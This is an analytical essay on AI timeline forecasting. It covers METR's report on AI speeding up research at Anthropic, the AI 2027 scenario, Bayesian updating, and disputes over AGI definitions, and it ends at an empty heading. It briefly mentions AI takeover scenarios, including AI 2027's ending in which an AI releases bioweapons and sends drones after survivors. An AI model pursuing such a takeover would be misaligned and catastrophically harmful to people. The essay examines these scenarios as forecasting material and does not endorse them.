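In November 2026 METR published much more direct evidence about how far AI was speeding up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

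The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. The public part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines benchmark scores. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

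Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, whereas titotal could run the code behind *AI 2027*.

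In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling of the overall pace of progress would imply. She did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted report. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Keeping up the pace takes still more because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and she suggested that AI must now be speeding researchers up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had put the figure at twelvefold in informal polls.

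In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains that he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the figure after considering what people would give up to use AI. He calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli took that to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

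The survey probably understates the effect of AI, since it compares new models with a slightly older one rather than with none, and Tadepalli expected the true figure to be higher. His point about experiments is harder to answer. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. A company would naturally give more of that compute to researchers who had become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 24% faster with no extra help from AI.

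### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given under a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

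| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight line through the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In the same update, they gave a 35% to 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028.

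titotal's central objection mostly fails against these numbers, because a straight line cannot reach infinity by a fixed date and yet it also gives 2027. The line does assume that the past year's pace will last. If some of the acceleration came from a one-off burst of experiments, as Tadepalli's argument would allow, the date moves back.

The earliest date in the table has a weaker basis. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 of the model's runs produced an effect as large as METR's, and the forecasters kept only those runs. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and the world happens to be one of its unusual cases. But such an unlikely result is also evidence that something is wrong with the model, in which case the remaining runs may not predict well what comes next. The forecasters looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs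 to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) shared much of their alarm but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a realistic possibility.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection would stand even if METR were right about everything. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research. The 35% to 65% forecast concerns AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and people who expect that to take a long time usually dispute the link between the two. They expect a shortage of something outside the laboratory, such as data on how people do other jobs. If a person already believed that progress would stall there, he argued,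 nothing in METR's report should change their mind. (He found such a bottleneck plausible but had not studied the question enough to argue for it.)

The modellers have a case for the step, because an AI that outperforms the best human researchers can work on whatever its successors still can't do, including learning from less data. The approach behind *AI 2027* was to estimate how long people would need for each advance without AI's help, then allow for AI speeding up the research. Greenblatt, defending that approach, suggested that unaided people might take about five years to get from superhuman coders to AI that could automate all of AI research. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time it takes to train a new system, which made very fast jumps less likely.

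The effect of this step depends on how much of the work can speed up. Suppose getting from superhuman AI research to expert-level ability in everything else would take people three years, and a superhuman AI researcher arriving in mid-2027 works ten times as fast. If all the work speeds up, it takes under four months, and the broader milestone arrives in 2027. If one of the three years is spent collecting data in hospitals, courts and factories at the usual speed, the work takes more than 14 months, and the milestone arrives in the autumn of 2028.

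The effect on the probabilities is just as large. If there is a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives before 2028, a 50% chance of the broader milestone requires a 71% chance that it follows soon enough. Someone who puts that second chance at 30% gets 21% overall from the same evidence about Anthropic.

The assumption therefore fails the sensitivity test, but it is not hidden in the modellers' own work. They define the two milestones separately, forecast both, and publish a model in which anyone can change how quickly one leads to the other. Their argument for the step from one to the other is reasonable, though it has little direct evidence so far. The assumption becomes hidden when somebody cites METR's report as the reason to expect AI that can do everyone's job by the end of 2027, because METR gathered no evidence on whether progress in AI research carries over to the rest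 of the economy that quickly.

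## Is a fast scenario evidence if nobody has ruled it out?

Nobody has shown that automated AI research can't transform the rest of the economy by the end of 2027, so a fast scenario remains possible. But nobody has ruled out the slow scenarios either. An observation supports the fast scenario only if it was more likely under that scenario than under the alternatives.

### What three quiet years are worth

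Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if fast ÷ chance of it if slow)

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses about transformative AI equally likely. Under the fast one, it has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and under the slow one, a 2% chance. The chance of three years passing without arrival is 51% under the fast hypothesis (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 94% under the slow one. If that happens, the forecaster should lower their belief in the fast hypothesis from 50% to 35%, and their estimate of the chance of arrival within the next ten years from 54% to 43%.

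The three quiet years count against the fast hypothesis, but the starting belief still matters more. Someone who began 90% sure of it is now 83% sure, and someone who began 10% sure is now 6% sure, so they disagree almost as much as before.

AI progress short of transformative AI can outweigh the loss of belief in the fast hypothesis. A result 1.84 times as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the slow one brings that belief back to 50%. If AI passes a test in those three years that it had a 60% chance of passing under the fast hypothesis and a 15% chance under the slow one, belief in the fast hypothesis ends up at 69%, above the original 50%.

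Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. If believers in the slow hypothesis would have said 2.3% and believers in the fast one 20% (I invented the 20% figure), this result raises the probability of the fast hypothesis from 35% to 83%.

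A jump that large from one competition should arouse suspicion, because people tend to quote the forecasts that failed most badly. One version of the slow hypothesis also holds that AI will quickly master problems with checkable answers but take decades over everything else. On that version, the medal was no great surprise, nor was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's Claude model in November 2026. But sceptics can claim this only if they held that version beforehand.

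### Why a detailed story feels likely

Critics suspect that fast scenarios gain credibility from their detail rather than from evidence. *AI 2027* tells its story in great detail. In one of its endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker (2026) quotes this ending at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it may also make the ending easier to believe. If ten steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

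The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar complaint about arguments for AI catastrophe. He wrote that because destroying is easier than creating, "the case for destruction is so much more readily articulable", and that people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

Adding up the probabilities also weakens the case of critics who attack one story at a time. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He may be right about each of them. But if there were a hundred separate routes to early transformative AI, each with a 0.3% chance of being the one that happens, their total probability would be 30%, even though each one was far-fetched.

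A scenario can also be useful without being probable. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what form the computers would take. Much of that demand went to laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks the planners should have hired a science-fiction writer. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gives a similar reason for *AI 2027*, saying that he and his co-authors could not find a good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

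Many readers still took it as a prediction. In Forethought's essay, Ord blames the media outlets that reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that wrongly implied its authors had been confident about 2027. Several also mistakenly compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how far the forecast had moved.

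The scenario was more than illustrative, though. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, and 2027 was still the team's most likely year at publication. Pinker therefore has some reason to treat the scenario as a forecast, and he does report that the medians were later than 2027. He is less careful when he puts 2027 beside Scott Alexander's estimate of the chance of human extinction, because 2027 was the date for AGI, and extinction comes three years later in the story.

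### Dates that slide

The most common complaint about forecasters is that they face no consequences for being wrong and just pick a later date when AGI doesn't arrive. AI Futures Project has published enough of Kokotajlo's past forecasts to check this, and his dates have moved in both directions. His median for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, then rose to 2028 in February 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. A few months later, he made his forecast for automated coding more than a year earlier.

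The complaint still has some merit. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. Anyone who followed only the median would have heard "in about five years" both times, even though three years had passed.

Whether that is a fault depends on what happened in between. In the example with two hypotheses, the median starts out about eight years away. If three years pass without transformative AI or any other news, the median is then about fourteen years away, so the forecaster should move the predicted date nine years later. Keeping the same near-term probability after such a period is a mistake unless the forecaster can point to progress that makes up for it. Kokotajlo can point to a great deal of progress between 2022 and 2026, so a median that stayed about five years away is defensible, provided the progress was enough to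 justify it.

A failed prediction can also make a forecast wider. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the forecasters' uncertainty. They answered that on average it should, but that they might become less confident if arrival came to look later, partly because growth in compute and research staff slows further into the future. Widening the forecast is legitimate as long as the probability of arrival in the next few years goes down. Otherwise, each failure would only make the forecast vaguer and harder to refute.

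### An appointment in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to set in advance how people should respond to a missed forecast. It asked people focused on AI doom to pause and seriously reconsider if January 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today". Valentine called this a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Giving the order early prevents the investor from later finding reasons to keep the share.

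Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but actually loops. Valentine explained it as some people projecting an old private fear onto the world, but admitted this might be entirely wrong. One reader answered that even if the predictions proved distorted, that would not show trauma was the cause.

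The strongest objection was to the choice of year. A commenter wrote that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80% of registered predictions gave no reason to treat 2028 as a test. He has a point, because a missed date counts heavily only against people who were confident of it. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance of arrival by January 2028, a sceptic gave 2%, and an onlooker trusts them equally. If nothing arrives by then, the onlooker's trust in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 45%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9%.

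Other commenters proposed 2032 or 2034, because growth in compute should have slowed by about 2030 if transformative AI hadn't arrived. One suggested watching whether companies in 2027 and 2028 were still willing to start building training systems that draw five gigawatts of power. This is a better kind of test than Valentine's because the slow and fast hypotheses predict different results, and people can see the result before transformative AI arrives.

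Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". By December 2026, AI was proving famous theorems and METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, so few people would say that things felt as they had in mid-2025. The condition for reconsidering may well go unmet even if none of the events that *AI 2027* set in 2027 happen on time.

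The forecast could also change the outcome, a harder problem that the post itself raises. If 2027 passes quietly, someone can say that the warning worked. Valentine asked people to decide beforehand what they would expect to see in that case. A warning that worked should have visible effects, such as new laws or cancelled training runs. If there are none, the quiet year counts against the forecast.

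Some hypotheses give no date by which they could be proved wrong. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one participant believed that a single clever insight would cover at least half the remaining distance to AGI. Valentine recalled hearing for years that someone in a basement might have the crucial idea at any time. Another commenter pointed out that a person who said "two insights away" in 2010 and "one insight away" now could have been right both times, if the design behind modern language models was one of those two insights.

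That is true, and it shows how little the claim rules out. It becomes testable once its supporters attach a rate to it. If they give the insight a 5% chance of turning up in any year, and the rival view is that no such insight exists, ten years without it should lower an even belief to 37%. Supporters who won't give a rate can't use the claim to justify a probability for the next decade. (Greenblatt's 20% even if current progress fizzles is easier to examine, because he gave reasons for it.)

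### Preparing for something is not predicting it

Defenders of short timelines often answer that the stakes justify the attention. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. Ord recommends hedging by putting more effort into the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would warrant, since the world is least prepared for it.

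This is a sound argument about what to do, but it isn't evidence about how likely early arrival is. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth buying if the probability of that loss is above 1%. The mayor should buy it whether the probability is 2% or 40%, so townspeople who see the sandbags go up can't tell which figure the mayor has in mind.

They may guess the higher one. The commenter who objected to 2028 agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought this made sense, because those cases need action now, but he expected many people to conclude that forecasters had confidently predicted an early date. Valentine had nearly done so. Almost everything Valentine heard was about the next few years, so Valentine had not known that many people's most likely dates fell in the 2030s.

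Another commenter doubted that strategy explains much of the attention given to short forecasts. The commenter argued that short forecasts spread because they are striking, and that the extra attention this brings is unlikely to match what good planning would give them. The commenter proposed correcting for that attention first, then deciding how much extra weight early arrival deserves.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

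Critics can make the opposite mistake, which Scott Alexander, the blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, named in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. Alexander wrote that people had done this with AI timelines for years, arguing that the date was unknowable and behaving as if that made it distant.

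Alexander was criticizing an essay by Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that catastrophe from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander tried three versions of this argument in search of a stronger one.

Cowen may have meant that inventions almost never wipe out humanity. Alexander replied that one can also count the times a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, and he says the older species died out each time. The first comparison gives an extinction risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%. LessWrong members call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", and settling it requires an argument for one comparison over the other.

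Or Cowen may have meant that if there are a hundred possible outcomes, each has a probability of about 1%. That is the principle of indifference again, and the probability depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Finally, he may have meant that a claim without proof counts as false. Alexander compared this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

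These replies succeed against anyone who infers "not soon" from "nobody knows", but they don't answer a critic who argues that such a large change has a low prior probability and that the evidence so far is too weak to raise it much. That critic has given a reason for a low probability, and answering it requires better evidence.

Alexander then went too far when he wrote that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, and that anyone with a different number has to make a specific case. This can't be right for dated forecasts. "Transformative AI arrives before 2030", "it arrives in the 2030s" and "it arrives later or never" can't each have a 50% chance, because the total would be 150%. He had found the same error in the list of a hundred outcomes. A forecaster who gives the next decade 50% also has to make a case for that number.

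Alexander returned to the fallacy in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, accusing the model's bad-faith critics of using its imperfections to justify believing that everything was normal. Cotra's model turned out to be wrong in the direction they hadn't considered. But Alexander also advises there that probabilistic forecasts should prompt only small updates, and a small update won't move a sceptic from 2% to 40%.

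### Who has to prove what?

Williams's sceptic says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts the fastest transformation in history. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) puts that burden back on sceptics. Each generation of language models has been more intelligent than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says there is "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human ability.

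The lack of a ceiling at human level is a good reply to someone who is sure that AI will stop short of people. It rules out a near-zero probability that AI will ever surpass them, but AI could still reach human level across the board in 2028 or in 2060. The steady run of better models that Alexander cites is stronger evidence for an early date, because the slow and fast hypotheses can make different predictions about it.

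Under Bayes' rule, nobody bears a burden of proof. Sceptics with a low prior can start there, but they have to update as far as the evidence warrants. Institutions that impose a burden usually do so because one mistake is worse than the other. A criminal court presumes innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, whatever share of defendants is guilty. Similarly, a government could require AI companies to show that their systems are safe while thinking that transformative AI is probably decades away, so the requirement would not be evidence that early arrival is likely.

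Pinker and Valentine disagree about much, but both want forecasts that people can check. Pinker says that bets should concern verifiable predictions, and Valentine asked for predictions that could fail before 2028. Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tied forecasts to an objective measure, set a deadline, and waited. This method is not much use for predictions of human extinction, so Tetlock's latest project has AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well, down to the loss of a thousand lives. Timeline forecasters could similarly use milestones well short of transformative AI, provided that people who expect it soon and people who expect it later both write down their probabilities before the result is known.

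## Do the definitions of the milestone make early dates more likely?

Smaller milestones make forecasts easier to check, but they are also easy to confuse with larger ones. Critics of short timelines suspect that this happens a lot. For example, a forecaster defines "AGI" as a system that passes a list of tests, gives it a high chance of arriving within five years, and then urges governments to prepare because AGI will transform the world. The probability covers only passing the tests, and nobody has estimated how likely the transformation is.

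### What people mean by the milestone

The easiest target in common use is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A companion question sets a higher bar that includes robotics, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, copies the companion question's wording. Surveys use broader definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The usual definition of economic transformation appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a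 review for the research organisation RAND.

The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. AI research comes before office work as a whole because an AI that could do all office work could also do AI research.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast (date of a 50% chance, unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Metaculus question | One system passes a fairly undemanding Turing test, gets 90% on questions about ambiguous pronouns, matches the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, and learns the game Montezuma's Revenge from under 100 hours of play | September 2027 |
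| Stronger Metaculus question | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, assembles a model car, averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | November 2030 |
| AI research | A company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers without it | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
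| Nearly all remote work | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Every task | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2047 (Grace and colleagues) |
| Every occupation | For any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | 2116 (Grace and colleagues) |
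| Economic transformation | A change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, often measured as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth | 35% by 2040 for a change on the scale of agriculture or larger (Forecasting Research Institute) |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so the dates don't form a schedule. But they range from 2027 to 2116, and almost any of the milestones could be called "AGI" in a headline.

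The first two dates come from a 2026 snapshot of Metaculus. The median for the stronger question was June 2033 in October 2025 and moved 31 months earlier in about a year or less, while the median for the weaker one moved by only six weeks. The weaker question's criteria may explain the difference. They require a system to have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which is hard to arrange for a model trained on much of the internet. The date may therefore depend more on whether someone chooses to build a qualifying system than on what AI can do.

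Metaculus users also expected superintelligence about 28 months after the weaker milestone. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for an AI that can assemble a model car. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and a superintelligence might still need time to get good robot hands. Many users may also have answered without reading the definitions closely.

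Sarma and colleagues think forecasts on forecasting sites probably lean toward early dates because the sites need criteria that somebody can verify, which makes the milestone narrower and so easier to reach.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would beat people at every task, and asked 774 the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance 69 years later for jobs than for tasks.

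The gap affects the near term as well. The researchers gave a 10% chance that all jobs would be automatable by 2037. For all tasks, they gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. Quoting the question about tasks instead of the one about jobs therefore roughly triples the probability for 2037, and few readers would notice the difference in wording.

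The same gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't a fluke. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate, they may well have picked a later date.

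In a preprint of their survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. The second mistake is evidently easy to make, because Sarma and colleagues make it too when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, which the question ruled out.

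The way respondents were asked to answer made a large difference even when the definition stayed the same. Half named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which method is more accurate. The published date of 2047 combines both, and using only one could have given 2040 or 2057.

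Small changes in the share of tasks AI must be able to do also move the forecast date a long way. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do half of all paid human tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time.

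Later surveys give different dates. Most of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected AI to beat people at every task by about 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for the narrower, non-physical milestone, assuming it is reached this century, which they thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, their answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

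The institute also asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as asking when AGI will exist. It had missed a similar distinction in an earlier round of the survey. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a fast scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario. It corrected the wording after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out the error.

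### AGI that has already arrived

Under the least demanding definitions, AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that existing language models have general intelligence. According to Johnson's summary for their university, they reason that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require a humanlike mind, a body or superhuman ability. They propose three levels of evidence. The first is roughly a Turing test, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that current models pass the first two levels,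 and that we don't require more than this of people.

Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this conclusion depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant. *AGI definitional chaos and diagnostic* objected that the definition leaves out understanding, agency and autonomy, so current systems satisfy it "by stipulation".

Who is right about the meaning of "AGI" hardly matters for forecasting. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI had arrived by early 2026 without an industrial revolution. Anyone who adopts their definition therefore can't treat AGI as transformative by definition and has to forecast the transformation separately. Chen and colleagues don't make the mistake that critics of short timelines complain about. They treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it, and Chen objects to confusing general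 intelligence with superintelligence.

Ord thought it debatable whether the models of early 2026 counted as AGI, and chose a more demanding milestone, the point at which plans made today would stop working. His examples were AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

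A reader objected that these examples differ greatly from one another and are just as vague as AGI. People could argue for years over whether an AI "could" take over, or whether someone is permanently unemployable or merely unemployed. Ord agreed that his examples were vague and that one could happen without the others, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose. If he forecast the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs, he would have to work out how that related to the deadline for making AI safe. He would also get stuck on the last 1%, which might remain only because the law requires a human to take responsibility.

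I think the vagueness does more damage than Ord allows.

Ord first joins his examples with "or", but his own forecast describes AI that could take over *and* is already doubling the pace of progress. Suppose each has a 30% chance of happening within ten years. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 51% and the chance of both 9%. In reality they are closely related, so the gap is smaller, but readers still have to check the exact sentence to know which event the one-in-five chance within five years refers to. Still, Ord's definition attaches the probability and the importance to the same event, unlike most uses of "AGI".

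Another reader of the essay disagreed with Ord's advice to keep long timelines in mind, and gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. Ord gave a 20% chance of an AI that could take over the world in the same period. Some of the difference may be real disagreement, but some of it is because they were forecasting different milestones.

### If one milestone leads to the next

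Defenders of short timelines have a good reply to this objection. *AI 2027* argues that automated AI research would help bring about more ambitious milestones, so a forecast for a modest milestone also has implications for those.

The same forecast for a modest milestone can imply different chances of transformation within a decade, depending on the delay between the two. Suppose the modest milestone has a 7% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, for a total of 70%, and that transformation follows after a fixed time. The chance of transformation within the decade is 63% if the delay is one year, 35% if it is five years, and zero if it is twenty years.

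Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about this delay. She thinks many of the less worried people now expect AGI soon but expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world. To make the disagreement concrete, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and other physical technology. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year.

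The fastest view is that AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. A slower view is that this feedback loop also requires automating physical work, including the factories that make chips, so progress is more gradual, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect neither, and think automated science would speed up progress modestly or only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

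She also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. A less demanding definition makes the date of AGI earlier and lengthens the delay between AGI and transformation by the same amount, so the date of transformation doesn't change. Someone who predicts "AGI in 2027" and a sceptic who hears the prediction may disagree less, or much more, than either thinks about what the world will be like in 2035.

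AI researchers were unsure how long the delay would be. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically after machines could beat people at every task. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. So someone who gives that milestone a 50% chance within ten years and accepts the 20% figure gets only a 10% chance that it arrives in that time and the speed-up follows within two years.

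Only 35 Metaculus users forecast global economic growth five years after AGI. They expected 7.4% a year, with half of the probability between 3.4% and 11.6%. A rate of 7.4% is more than double the usual rate of about 3%, but far short of a tenfold acceleration. Another 28 users expected the share of Americans with jobs to fall to about 40%, from around 60% today. Many people would call that transformative even if growth was disappointing, so the choice of measure matters as much for the final milestone as for the early ones.

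### Writing code and shipping software

Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that large productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Capable AI might also help with its own adoption.

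Programming is the best place to look for a delay today, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

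Releases may have risen less than coding activity because AI sped up only the coding, while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build took as long as before. If so, and coding became 2.8 times as fast while releases rose by 30%, coding must have been about 36% of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would still take the same time. These numbers are rough, because coding activity is an imperfect measure of speed and the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase found, 180%.

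This is good evidence against assuming that a speed-up in one task means an equal speed-up in the economy. It counts most against forecasts that use an early milestone, such as automated coding, as a stand-in for transformation. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of large effects from AI that can do all the work, because an AI that beats people at every task could also do the testing and reviewing, although customers would still have to want the software.

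The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some reason to think that transformation might come before AGI. On average, its experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. An AI that excelled at science but did a few office jobs poorly would not meet the institute's definition of AGI, yet it could still remake the economy. Strict definitions can therefore make early change look less likely than the same experts think it is.

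### Raising the bar afterwards

People can also change a definition after AI meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but accuses Marcus of changing the standard too. Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI, but then argued from ten requirements in a bet instead, several of which look more like superintelligence.

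People can have good reason to make a milestone harder to reach, because a test can turn out to measure less than they had supposed. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, and 24 years to beat people at every task. Less than three years later, AI disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, but it still can't do every task. It's sensible to conclude that such proofs were a poor guide to general ability, though people who had treated them as one should admit that they have changed their minds.

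Fixed criteria prevent this, which is the main advantage of the Metaculus questions despite their odd contents. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has the opposite problem, because AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees. If panellists expect one another to keep raising their standards as AI improves, they will give later dates for the same expected progress.

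## Were the frameworks built by people who already expected AI soon?

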